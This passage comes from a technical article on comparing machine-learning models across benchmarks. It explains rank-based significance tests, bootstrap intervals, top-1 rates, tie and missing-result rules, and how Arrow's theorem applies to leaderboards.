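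Because later statisticians found this statistic too conservative, Demšar converts it to a corrected one:

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(M − 1) − χ²) = 13 × 9.28 / (42 − 9.28) = 3.69

If the versions were equivalent, F would exceed 2.85 only 5% of the time. Demšar therefore concludes that they are not all equivalent.

To find out which versions differ, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test. Two mean ranks differ significantly if the gap between them is at least the critical difference,

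CD = q × √(M(M + 1) / (6N))

where q comes from a table and increases with the number of models, because more pairs mean more chances of a false alarm. For four models q is 2.569, and the critical difference is 1.25. The largest gap in the table, between the untuned version and the one with both settings tuned, is only 1.179. The Friedman test thus finds that some versions differ, but the Nemenyi test can't identify a single pair.

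Whether tuning m makes a significant difference depends on the test. The version with m tuned leads the untuned version by 1.143 places, which is significant under the Nemenyi test at the 10% level, where the critical difference is 1.12, but not at the 5% level. A researcher who had planned only to compare the tuned versions with the untuned one could use a less strict test, such as Bonferroni–Dunn or Holm's procedure. The difference narrowly misses significance under Bonferroni–Dunn but is significant under Holm's procedure.

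Demšar also compares these two versions alone with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 14 differences in AUC by size and adds up the ranks of the gains and losses separately. The sums are 93 and 12, and the difference is significant because the smaller sum is below 21. Because several tests are defensible, researchers should choose one before they see the results.

Adding scenarios shrinks the critical difference, but halving it takes four times as many. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmark for neural networks that process graphs, warns that ten tasks are rarely enough to establish a small gap. If the mean ranks in Demšar's table had stayed the same, the largest gap would have been significant with 16 datasets, while the gap of 0.25 between the untuned version and the one with cf tuned would have needed about 350.

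In the running example, the Friedman statistic is 2.8, below the 6.4 needed for significance with three models and five scenarios. A's first place by mean rank is therefore not significant, and neither was B's lead in average error.

Researchers may lose little by testing ranks instead of scores. Friedman compared the rank test with analysis of variance, the standard test for differences between averages, on 56 problems. Demšar reports that the two tests agreed on 50 of them about whether the result was significant at the 5% level. On four of the other six, only the rank test found a significant difference.

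Papers often show the results in a critical difference diagram, which places each model at its mean rank on a line and joins models with a bar if the test finds no significant difference between them. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues report that these diagrams are ubiquitous in research on classifying time series. Models joined by a bar may still differ in performance, and adding other models to the comparison can change whether two models are joined.

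### Resampling the scenarios

The bootstrap estimates how much a mean rank would change with a different selection of scenarios. A researcher draws N scenarios at random from the N in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's mean rank. Each draw takes a whole column of the error table, so every model is ranked on the same scenarios. After a thousand or more repetitions, the range that contains the middle 95% of a model's mean ranks serves as its confidence interval.

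In the running example, A's mean rank in a resample depends only on how often S5 is drawn, so its distribution can be calculated exactly. The mean rank is 1.0 if S5 is absent (33% of resamples), 1.4 if S5 appears once (41%) and 1.8 if it appears twice (20%), and the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.2. A has the best mean rank in about 91% of resamples. The winner by average error is less stable. B wins whenever S5 appears, which is 67% of the time, and A wins otherwise.

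The 91% figure makes the evidence for A look stronger than it is. Every resample draws from the same five scenarios, and if two models were equally good, one or the other would still win at least four of five scenarios 37.5% of the time.

Confidence intervals also depend on what is resampled. Zhao and colleagues tested every model on five random splits of each dataset into training and test data, but they resampled datasets rather than splits. They point out that extra splits make the result on each dataset more precise but don't add datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, instead resamples dataset-split pairs. Results from the same dataset tend to be similar, so intervals calculated this way are probably too narrow as a guide to results on new datasets.

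Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. If both do badly on the same scenarios, their results rise and fall together across resamples, and the difference between them can vary much less than either result. For this reason, Shchur and colleagues report intervals only for comparisons between two models.

The bootstrap works reasonably well for the mean rank, which is an ordinary average, provided there are enough scenarios. It is less reliable for a model's final position on a leaderboard. Suppose two models are equally good, but one is slightly ahead by luck. The resamples come from the same data, so they reproduce the lead as if it were real. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by drawing fewer test cases in each resample than the benchmark contains. Smaller resamples vary more, so an accidental lead is small compared with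 that variation.

The paper applies this method to SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks and results for 173 models, drawing 268 tasks at a time. Two models tied for first, each solving 79.2% of the tasks. They came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, while the third-place model came first in 26.4%. By the paper's criterion, 13 models belong to the top group.

Neuhof and Benjamini measured the problem using simulated data, where the true ranks on each task are known. Ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when there were ties. The drop is partly due to a strict criterion that required a tied model's interval to contain every rank the tied models share. However, intervals built from tests between pairs of models met the same criterion 98% of the time.

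### Questions, prompts or subjects: ranking uncertainty on MMLU

How certain a ranking looks can depend more on what a researcher counts as one independent result than on the choice of test. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show this on MMLU in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used 15 language models' answers to 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, with each question asked in 100 wordings, for a total of 570,000 answers per model.

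They rank the models by average accuracy and compare every pair with a t-test to find an interval for each rank. If three of the 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, its true rank should lie between 4 and 6. The choice of unit affects the standard error of the average difference between two models, but not the difference itself.

Counting every answer as an independent result makes the ranking look more settled than it is, because it treats 10,000 answers about virology as separate pieces of evidence when they come from 100 questions in one field. The models' intervals don't overlap when answers are counted this way. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted each subject as one result, the intervals did overlap, and three different models could have been in fourth place. When they counted each wording of the prompt as one result, the ranking looked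 settled again, even with only 57 of the wordings, so the smaller number of subjects doesn't fully explain the overlap. The models' relative performance varies much more between subjects than between wordings.

Subjects are the right unit for anyone who treats MMLU as evidence of general knowledge, because the question is then how the models would do on other subjects. Even the intervals based on subjects may be too narrow, since the 57 subjects weren't chosen at random. The narrower intervals are relevant only to how the models compare on this particular exam. They can also separate models whose differences are too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a difference of more than two percentage points, the intervals overlapped for every choice of unit.

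The study also found 27 subjects, including virology, that hardly separate the models. In each, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. A mean rank over all 57 subjects would give these 27 almost half the weight, although the order of the models within them is largely noise. The noise wouldn't favour any particular model, but it would pull the mean ranks towards the midpoint of 8 and make the models look more alike than they are on the other 30 subjects.

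## Counting how often a model comes first

A model's top-1 rate is the share of scenarios on which it has the lowest error. In the running example, A has the lowest error on four of the five scenarios and B on the fifth, so the top-1 rate is 80% for A, 20% for B and 0% for C. (If models share first place, the rate also depends on how researchers divide the credit.)

The three summaries now give three different orders. The order is B, C, A by average error; A, C, B by mean rank; and A, B, C by top-1 rate.

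### What the rate estimates

If the scenarios are a random sample of the ones a user will face, the top-1 rate estimates a model's chance of coming first on the next scenario. Painsky shows that it is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed wins most probable. The argument assumes that results on different scenarios are independent and that the mix of scenarios stays the same. How badly a model does when it doesn't come first has no effect on the estimate.

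The top-1 rates of all the models add up to 100%, so M equally good models would each have an expected rate of 1/M. B's 20% is below this chance level among three models, but it would be ten times the chance level among 50. One of the studies that Painsky reanalyses included 51 classifiers from Weka, a machine-learning software package. Among these, Rotation Forest had the highest top-1 rate, 13.7%, which is about seven times the chance level of 2%. Even so, always choosing it would have missed the best classifier on about six of every seven datasets.

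### Models that never come first

C comes second on four of the five scenarios and misses first place on S3 by only 0.1, but its top-1 rate is 0, the same as for a model that comes last on all five.

Counting first places can't rank models that never come first, and on some leaderboards these are the majority. In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied several voting rules to GLUE, a language benchmark with nine datasets and a diagnostic test. At most ten of the 30 systems on the leaderboard could therefore win a test outright. Counting first places left 25 systems tied with another system, while the Borda count produced no ties. The human baseline had the second-highest number of first places because people scored best on several tests, but it ranked much lower by average score.

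A model can have the highest top-1 rate even if it comes last in every scenario it doesn't win. Suppose one of ten models wins 20% of the scenarios and comes last in the rest, while the other nine share the remaining wins equally. The first model has the highest top-1 rate, since the others win only about 9% each, but its mean rank is 8.2, the worst of the ten.

A model can also have the best average rank without ever coming first. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, added an imaginary model to the results of 27 real ones on the 51 datasets of TabArena. This model came sixth on every dataset, so its top-1 rate was zero, but its average rank was better than that of any real model.

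### How the top-1 rate limits the mean rank

If a model comes first on a share p of the scenarios, its rank on the others is at best 2 and at worst M. Therefore

2 − p ≤ mean rank ≤ p + (1 − p)M

With p = 0.8 and M = 3, A's mean rank must lie between 1.2 and 1.4. It is 1.4 because A is last on the only scenario it doesn't win. C's mean rank must lie between 2 and 3, and is 2.2.

Solving the right-hand side for p gives

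p ≤ (M − mean rank) / (M − 1)

which is the mean win rate. A model's top-1 rate therefore can't exceed its mean win rate, and the two are equal only if the model is last whenever it isn't first. Both are 80% for A.

With many models, these limits are very wide. *EpiCastBench* (2026) compares 15 models that forecast epidemics. In the long-term forecasts, Google's TimesFM has the best mean rank, 2.21, which alone is compatible with any top-1 rate from 0 to 91%. Random Forest's mean rank in the same forecasts is 5.89, but it has the lowest error on one Canadian series.

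A model that comes first on half the scenarios and last on the other half gets only a middling mean rank. This helps explain the result of a second simulation by Tschalzev and colleagues, in which the imaginary model was always either first or last. Even when it was first on more than half of the datasets, it missed the top ten on four of TabArena's five main measures. They conclude that leaderboards mostly reward models for being consistent and avoiding failure. They accept this for choosing a default model, but object that it hides models that outperform all others on particular kinds of data.

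### Near-copies split the wins

In voting theory, counting first places is the plurality rule, under which each voter names only a favourite. Its best-known weakness is that similar candidates take votes from each other. To see the same effect with models, suppose a developer retunes A very slightly and enters the result as a fourth model, D:

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Top-1 rate without D | Top-1 rate with D |
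|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 60 | 80% | 20% |
| B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 55 | 0% | 0% |
| D | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 60.1 | – | 60% |

A's top-1 rate drops from 80% to 20%, level with B's, although A hasn't changed and D's errors differ from A's by at most 1%. The 20% correctly measures how often A is the best of the four, but it is a poor guide to whether A is a good choice, since a user who picked A over D would lose almost nothing. Treating A and D as one family brings the rate back to 80%.

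Pairwise comparisons suffer less from this problem than a count of first places, where a copy that is only slightly better takes the whole win. Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026), in *EnergyBench*, a live benchmark of forecasts for European power markets, warn that entering several versions of nearly the same model takes some wins away from those versions and from their rivals. Their warning is about a rating based on pairwise wins, where a copy affects a model's record only through the comparisons between the two. A's mean win rate, for example, falls from 80% to 67% when D joins.

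Painsky encountered the problem in a study of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets. Many of the classifiers were the same algorithm in different software, so the winner on each dataset was largely a matter of chance. Painsky therefore kept only the 51 Weka versions.

New releases can also take wins from older models by being better. Tschalzev and colleagues count the datasets on which a model is alone at the top after a significance test. By this count, TabPFNv2 would have stood alone on 17 of TabArena's 51 datasets when it came out. Now that the benchmark includes two later TabPFN releases and several other newer models, TabPFNv2 stands alone on none, while nine other models each stand alone on at least one. To credit earlier progress, they also show which model first reached the current best performance on each dataset.

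Models that never win don't affect other models' top-1 rates. Without C, A would still have 80% and B 20%. Adding a hundred models that never win would not change these rates either, whereas adding weak models can change mean ranks. But the hundred extra models would lower the chance level from 33% to about 1%, making A's 80% look more impressive for no good reason.

### Sampling error

With N independent scenarios, the standard error of a top-1 rate p is

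√(p(1 − p) / N)

A top-1 rate of 40% over 20 scenarios has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Halving the standard error would take 80 scenarios.

Comparing two models is harder still, because every scenario that one model wins is one the other can't. If their rates are p and q, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p + q − (p − q)²) / N]

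With 20 scenarios and rates of 40% and 25%, this comes to about 18 points, more than the 15-point gap.

The first formula misleadingly gives a standard error of zero for a model that has never won. A model with a true top-1 rate of 45% would win none of five scenarios about 5% of the time, so C's record in the running example doesn't show that it would never come first.

### Credit for second and third place

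The top-k rate is a less strict measure. It is the share of scenarios on which a model is among the k best, and its chance level is k/M. In the running example, the top-2 rate is 80% for A, 40% for B and 80% for C, so C is now level with A.

The top-k rates also show how the top-1 rate and the mean rank are related. A model with rank r on a scenario is among the k best for every k from r upwards, which is M − r of the values from 1 to M − 1. Averaging over scenarios gives

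mean rank = M − (top-1 rate + top-2 rate + … + top-(M − 1) rate)

C's mean rank is 3 − (0 + 0.8) = 2.2. The mean rank therefore weights every top-k rate equally, while the top-1 rate uses only one of them.

Some voting rules fall between counting first places and averaging ranks. Rofin and colleagues include the Dowdall rule, which gives a model 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. TabArena's harmonic mean rank puts models in the same order, because a model's harmonic mean rank is the reciprocal of its average Dowdall score. In the running example, A has 4.33 points, B has 2.5 and C has 2.33, so B finishes just ahead of C, although C has the better mean rank.

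Second places can help estimate how often a model will come first. On TabZilla, a collection of difficult tabular datasets, Painsky found that CatBoost and XGBoost won equally often, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost five times. Painsky's method estimates the chance of winning from a weighted sum of first, second and third places, using the weights that best predict the winner on datasets left out of the calculation. It estimates a 27.8% chance of winning for XGBoost and 24.5% for CatBoost.

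In cross-validation on TabZilla, this method predicted winners better than the plain top-1 rate, with an average loss of 1.78 against 1.86 (lower is better). The gains were smaller in two other studies (3.32 against 3.34, and 2.42 against 2.45). Painsky also describes a case where such weighting backfires, in which one algorithm always comes second and so never wins, as is nearly true of C.

### Figures that resemble the top-1 rate

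Top-1 accuracy, a standard measure in image classification, is the share of test cases for which a classifier's first guess is the correct label. It doesn't depend on how other models perform. A classifier can have a top-1 accuracy of 95% and a top-1 rate of zero if another classifier is slightly more accurate on every dataset.

A pairwise win rate is the share of scenarios on which a model beats one particular rival. *Timestral* (2026), a report on a family of forecasting models, finds that its 209-million-parameter model beats every selected competitor on a majority of tasks, on each of four benchmarks. A model can do this without coming first on any task. For example, a model that comes second on three tasks, behind a different rival each time, beats each of those three rivals on two of the tasks but never comes first. The mean win rate, which averages over all rivals, can also be much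 higher than the top-1 rate. Among the 51 Weka classifiers, Rotation Forest's mean rank of about 10 corresponds to a mean win rate of about 82%, nearly six times its top-1 rate.

A top-1 rate is easily confused with the share of bootstrap resamples in which a model has the best overall score. In *UnityBench-Mini3D*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 32 combinations of AI model and coding software on 77 game-development tasks, then resampled the tasks 100,000 times. The overall leader, GPT 5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex, had the best overall score in 31.69% of the resamples and was in the top three in 78.50%. These percentages measure how certain its overall lead is, not how many tasks it wins. Its top-1 rate is 14% if each of the benchmark's seven skill categories counts as one scenario, because it comes first only in particles and shaders.

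If one model really has the best overall score, its share of first places in resamples approaches 100% as the benchmark grows, while its top-1 rate settles at the share of scenarios it wins. In *TraceDance* (2026), which tests language models as agents, Claude Opus 4.8 has the best overall pass rate in 99.9% of resamples of 107 small benchmarks. It passes only 33.5% of the tests and leads the next model by 4.2 points, and readers can't tell from the 99.9% how many of the 107 benchmarks it comes first on. In the running example, B wins only 20% of the scenarios but has the lowest average error in 67% of resamples.

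### Whether first places and mean ranks agree in practice

Mean rank and top-1 rate often give the same clear leader but order the models behind it differently. Rotation Forest is first by both among the Weka classifiers. Painsky also reanalysed a study of 20 models on 111 tabular datasets, where AutoGluon leads by both, with a top-1 rate of 35%. The next two by top-1 rate are a support vector machine (9%) and ResNet (8%), but by mean rank they are CatBoost and LightGBM. A top-1 rate of 9% on 111 datasets has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the top-1 order below AutoGluon is not reliable.

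Weather forecasting provides a case where the leaders differ. *FlexCast* (2026) compares a new model with three others at five lead times (how far ahead they forecast). Ranking its published errors gives:

| Model | 6 hours | 1 day | 4 days | 7 days | 10 days | Top-1 rate | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexCast | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 2.2 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 2.0 |
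| FuXi | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% | 2.8 |
| FengWu | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0% | 3.0 |

FlexCast has more first places, but Pangu-Weather has the better mean rank. Like A in the running example, FlexCast has a mean rank at the upper limit for its top-1 rate, because it is last whenever it isn't first.

FlexCast's 60% top-1 rate is a poor estimate of its chance of being best on a new forecast, because the five lead times aren't a random sample. Without the 10-day column, FlexCast and Pangu-Weather would have two first places each. A forecaster who knows the lead time can do better by using the table to choose Pangu-Weather for forecasts of up to a day and FlexCast for four days or more.

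## Ties, near-ties and missing results

On the mushroom data in Demšar's table, all four versions of the decision-tree program score a perfect 1.000, so each gets rank 2.5 when tied versions share the average of their ranks. Other tie rules are common, and the choice of rule determines which version comes first overall.

### Tie rules

Under the lowest shared rank, tied models all get the best of the places they share. If two models tie for second place, both get rank 2 and the next model gets rank 4. Dense ranking leaves no gap, so the next model would get rank 3. A program can also break ties at random or by the order in which the models are listed, which is often alphabetical.

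The table below applies these rules to Demšar's results, with the ranks in the order untuned, m tuned, cf tuned, both tuned. On the iris data, the versions with m tuned and with both settings tuned tie for second.

| Rule | Ranks on iris | Ranks on mushroom | Mean rank, m tuned | Mean rank, both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1, 2.5, 4, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.000 | 1.964 |
| Lowest shared rank | 1, 2, 4, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.786 | 1.786 |
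| Dense rank | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.786 | 1.786 |
| Order of the columns | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.929 | 2.143 |

With average ranks, the version with both settings tuned is narrowly ahead of the version with m tuned, and under the next two rules they are level. Breaking ties by column order puts the version with m tuned first, but reversing the columns would put it second again. Over many draws, random tie-breaking gives the same mean ranks as the average rule. A single draw has a 50% chance of putting the version with both settings tuned ahead, a 35% chance of putting the one with m tuned ahead, and a 15% chance of leaving them level.

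Giving tied models their average rank, or breaking ties at random or by column order, keeps the sum of the ranks on a scenario at M(M + 1)/2 for M models, which is 10 for four. Giving tied models the lowest shared rank reduces the sum by t(t − 1)/2 for a tie between t models. On the mushroom data, where all four models tie, the sum drops from 10 to 4. Across Demšar's table, the average of the models' mean ranks drops from 2.5 to 2.34. The formulas for the Friedman test and the mean win rate no longer apply under the lowest shared rank.

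Giving tied models the lowest shared rank also counts a tie as a full win, because a model's rank then depends only on how many models beat it. This helps models that tie often. The version with m tuned catches up with its rival because it is in four ties and the rival is in three.

Different purposes can call for different tie rules. Within a competition, Wiesenfarth and colleagues give tied algorithms the lowest rank they share, so two equal leaders both win, but they use average ranks when combining several tasks. They break ties at random for a type of chart that needs a separate place for each algorithm.

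In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) use the lowest shared rank on a much larger table. Their system chooses or blends forecasting models for each of the 97 test configurations of GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark. In September 2026 they added it to the 129 entries with complete results, ranked all 130 on each configuration, and averaged the ranks. TW3Cast came third with a mean rank of 19.4, between entries at 19.2 and 19.7.

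The tie rule could have decided third place only if exact ties were common. In a two-way tie, each entry ranks half a place better under the lowest shared rank than under the average rule. Closing a gap of 0.2 in mean rank over 97 configurations would therefore take about 39 two-way ties that involved one of the two entries but not the other. Exact ties are probably much rarer than that if the errors have many decimals.

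### Shared first places

The top-1 rate needs a tie rule too. The four versions in Demšar's table have 2, 4, 1 and 6 outright first places on the 14 datasets, and all four tie for first on the mushroom data.

| Credit for a shared first place | Untuned | m tuned | cf tuned | Both tuned | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 16% | 30% | 9% | 45% | 100% |
| Full credit for each | 21% | 36% | 14% | 50% | 121% |
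| No credit | 14% | 29% | 7% | 43% | 93% |

If models that tie for first place each get full credit, the top-1 rate measures how often no other model does better, which is useful to someone who only wants to avoid an inferior choice. If they get no credit, it measures how often a model is the sole winner. Splitting the credit equally among them keeps the sum of the models' rates at 100% and the chance level at 1/M for M models, so it is the best default for comparing rates.

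When every model tied for first gets full credit, easy scenarios can make all the models look like frequent winners. If all the models had perfect scores on half of the scenarios, each would have a top-1 rate of at least 50%. Without ties, a model's top-1 rate can't exceed its mean win rate, but two models that tied on everything would both have a top-1 rate of 100% and a mean win rate of 50%.

### Near-ties and rounding

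A tiny difference in error can change a rank, so measurement noise can decide the order of two models. A and C are only 0.1 apart on S3. If repeating that test typically shifted each error by 0.2, their order would be close to random. The 0.1 gap would still lower C's rank by one place, as much as an error 5 higher than B's does on S5.

When many models have similar errors, a small difference in error can change a model's rank by many places. Thierry and Rochet also tested a simpler version of their system, which differs from the full one on 70 of the 97 configurations. The full system had the lower error on 69 of those 70, with a median improvement of only 2.0%. Its mean rank over all 97 configurations was 19.4, against 38.0 for the simpler version. That is a gap of about 26 places, on average, over the 70 configurations where they differ.

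Rounding can turn small differences into ties. Demšar's table has ties on four of its 14 datasets. If the scores were rounded to two decimals (with halves rounded up), it would have ties on 11, and the total lead of the version with both settings tuned would grow from half a place to five. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. For example, 0.974 and 0.976 become 0.97 and 0.98. It is therefore safer to rank unrounded scores and round only for display. Demšar gives similar advice for the Wilcoxon test, which loses power when rounding creates many ties.

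### Should small differences count as ties?

Some researchers count only wins that are statistically significant on the individual dataset, because the others may be due to chance. Demšar counters with a hypothetical case in which algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. Chance could explain any one of these wins, but hardly all 1,000. If the two algorithms were equally good, the probability of A winning even ten out of ten would be only about 1 in 1,000. Treating the non-significant wins as ties would give A and B the same mean rank and top-1 rate, discarding overwhelming evidence that A is better.

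I think this argument succeeds against significance thresholds.

Random wins need no special treatment, because two equally good models will each get about half of them. TW3Cast's result against its simpler version resembles the thought experiment, since equally good systems would almost never split 70 configurations 69 to 1, even with some overlap in the data.

Whether a difference is significant also depends on how much data there is. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial that Demšar co-wrote, compares two simple classifiers on 54 datasets and finds a significant difference on only 19. On a dataset about hepatitis, the p-value is 0.077 with 15 test results and 0.048 with 100, so the extra results would turn a tie into a win, even though nearly all the differences in accuracy are under one percentage point. On another dataset the difference is not significant, but counting it as a tie would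 be a mistake, because the tutorial estimates only a 9% probability that the classifiers are within one point of each other.

But Demšar's argument shows only that A's advantage is real, and that advantage could still be too small to matter. The tutorial therefore recommends a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to be of interest, and suggests one percentage point for classification accuracy. Unlike a significance threshold, this range stays the same as the data grow. The tutorial also estimates the probability that the true difference lies within this range, so an uncertain result doesn't automatically become a tie.

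The width of the range is a matter of judgement. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) accepts that no limits are uniquely correct and suggests showing the results for several widths. A fixed width also brings back the problem of commensurability, which ranks were supposed to avoid. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, instead proposes judging the difference on each dataset relative to the noise in the measurements. This works for any metric, but it could again turn many small, consistent wins into ties.

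Near-equality also need not be transitive. Suppose two errors in the running example count as tied if the larger is at most 10% above the smaller. On S5, C (55) ties with both B (50) and A (60), but A and B do not tie because A's error is 20% above B's. No division of the models into tied groups fits all three comparisons. Counting half a place for each tie still gives usable ranks of 1.5 for B, 2 for C and 2.5 for A.

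The comparison depends heavily on the exact threshold. A leads C by 0.8 in mean rank without a threshold, by 0.6 with a threshold of 9% and by 0.3 with one of 10%. At 10%, C's top-1 rate rises from 0 to 40% if all unbeaten models split first place.

### Missing results

A model may have no result on a scenario because it crashed, ran out of memory or took too long, or because nobody could afford to run it. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that 82% of the biomedical competition tasks they surveyed gave no information on how the organisers handled missing results.

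Leaving missing results out of an average rewards models for failing on hard cases. If model A had crashed on S5, its average error over the other four scenarios would be 1.5, and it would move from last place to first. Maier-Hein and colleagues reanalysed competitions from 2015 and found that 25% of the 419 losing algorithms could have come first if only their most plausible results had been submitted.

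A missing result can be given the worst possible value. Roß, Reinke and colleagues (2020) did this in a competition to outline surgical instruments in images from keyhole surgery (*Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019*). All their scores had a minimum of 0, so a missing result counted as 0. One of their rankings used the score that an algorithm exceeded on 95% of the images, so an algorithm with no result on more than 5% of them would score 0 overall. This penalty is severe, but the competition was meant to test robustness. Errors such as RMSE have no worst possible value, although a model with a missing result can still be ranked last.

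Another remedy is to substitute the error of a simple baseline. When a model fails on a task in *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues give it the error of a forecast that repeats the previous season's values, so the model ties exactly with that baseline. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of software that builds prediction models automatically, substitutes a constant prediction, such as the average of the training data. It rejects a stronger substitute, a random forest, because training one on a large dataset takes a long time, and programs that crashed would get credit for that training without doing it.

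When a model may have seen a task's data in training, Shchur and colleagues also replace its result on that task with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Dropping such tasks for one model would mean comparing models on different tasks, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new entry. But the substitution can make models look alike. Moirai-2.0 has Chronos-Bolt's scores on 28 of the 100 tasks, which may partly explain why the two models' mean win rates are so close (67.4% and 67.0%).

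The choice of remedy can change the whole order. Suppose A crashes on S3 and S4, where it would have come first, and a baseline that isn't itself in the ranking has errors of 2.3 and 2.6 there. The mean ranks are then:

| Treatment of A's missing results | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only the models present | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.80 | A, C, B |
| Substitute the baseline's error | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.80 | C, A, B |
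| Give A the last rank | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.80 | C, B, A |
| Leave out S3 and S4 for every model | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 | A, B, C |

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more neutral method, which averages over every complete ranking compatible with the observed order. On S3, C beats B, so the possible rankings are A-C-B, C-A-B and C-B-A. A's average rank is 2, C's is 4/3 and B's is 8/3. Doing the same for S4 gives mean ranks of 1.80 for A, 1.93 for C and 2.27 for B.

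A model with no result always gets the middle rank under this method, which helps models that would have done badly and hurts those that would have done well. Himmi and colleagues tested the method by deleting scores at random from four language benchmarks. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, its rankings matched those from the complete data better than rankings by the average of the remaining scores did. The Kendall correlation was typically more than 0.1 higher. Part of that advantage may come from using ranks instead of averages. Random deletion is also a favourable test, because real failures are often concentrated on the largest or hardest datasets.

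How to treat a missing result should depend on why it is missing. A crash under the benchmark's normal conditions is itself a result, and penalizing it is reasonable for users who would face the same crash. If a result is missing only because nobody paid to run the model, ranking the model last would be unfair, and a neutral method or a comparison on shared scenarios makes more sense. Thierry and Rochet avoid the problem by excluding incomplete entries, but this changes which models are compared and therefore the ranks of those that remain.

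## How the choice of compared models changes the result

In the running example, A has the best mean rank of the three models. Suppose researchers now add six models that are worse than A, B and C on S1 to S4 and have errors between 55 and 60 on S5. No error of A, B or C changes, but A's rank on S5 falls from 3 to 9:

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Mean rank among three | Mean rank among nine |
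|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 → 9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Adding the six newcomers drops A from first place to third by mean rank, behind C and B. Four such newcomers would bring A level with C, but A falls behind B only when all six are added. The average errors of A, B and C don't change. Their top-1 rates don't change either, because none of the newcomers wins a scenario.

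### Why the other models matter

If there are no ties, the gap in rank between two models on a scenario is one plus the number of models between them. Before the six new models are added, A is ahead of C by two places on S1 and by one place on each of S2, S3 and S4, and behind by one place on S5. A therefore has a net lead of four places over five scenarios, or 0.8 in mean rank. All six new models rank between C and A on S5, so A falls seven places behind C there, and its lead of 0.8 in mean rank becomes a deficit of 0.4.

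Adding the newcomers also changes the ranking by mean win rate. A beats each of the eight other models on four of the five scenarios, so its mean win rate stays at 0.8. C and B beat the newcomers on every scenario, which raises C's mean win rate from 0.4 to 0.85 and B's from 0.3 to 0.825. A therefore falls from first to third, although it beats both C and B on four of the five scenarios.

Among the weather models compared earlier, FlexCast beats Pangu-Weather at three of the five lead times, so it would have the better mean rank if only those two were compared (1.4 against 1.6). Adding FuXi and FengWu puts Pangu-Weather ahead (2.0 against 2.2), because both added models rank between FlexCast and Pangu-Weather at the lead times where FlexCast loses. Removing either FuXi or FengWu would leave FlexCast and Pangu-Weather tied.

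### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Voting theorists call the requirement that mean rank breaks here the independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models should not depend on which other models take part. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can combine this requirement with a few others that seem just as reasonable. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks that use only the order of the models on each task. No such benchmark can meet all four of these conditions:

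- Non-dictatorship: there is no single task whose order always prevails, whatever the results on the other tasks.
- Pareto efficiency: a model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if two models are in the same order on every task in two comparisons, their overall order is the same in both, whichever other models take part.
- Universality: the benchmark has at least three tasks, and it gives a ranking for any list of three or more models and any combination of results.

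Mean rank and mean win rate meet the other three conditions, so they have to fail on independence. Zhang and Hardt show this with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R. They then add a fourth model, X, without changing the order of the first three on any task:

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, X, R |
| 5–7 | Q, R, P | Q, X, R, P |
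| 8–9 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, X |

Among the three, P and Q each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and R wins 7, so P and Q tie for first place. Q beats X on all nine tasks, while P beats it on only six, so Q now has 19 wins and P has 16. X is worse than Q at everything, and its arrival puts Q in first place. (Zhang and Hardt count each model among its own rivals, which makes the denominator 36, and they print 17/36 for P. A recount gives 16/36, and the order is the same.)

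Deciding each pair by majority vote would avoid this, since P beats Q on six of the nine tasks whether or not X is included. But Q beats R on seven tasks and R beats P on five, so the majorities form a cycle and give no ranking. By Arrow's theorem, if a rule uses only ranks and always produces a ranking, its ordering of two models must sometimes depend on which other models are compared.

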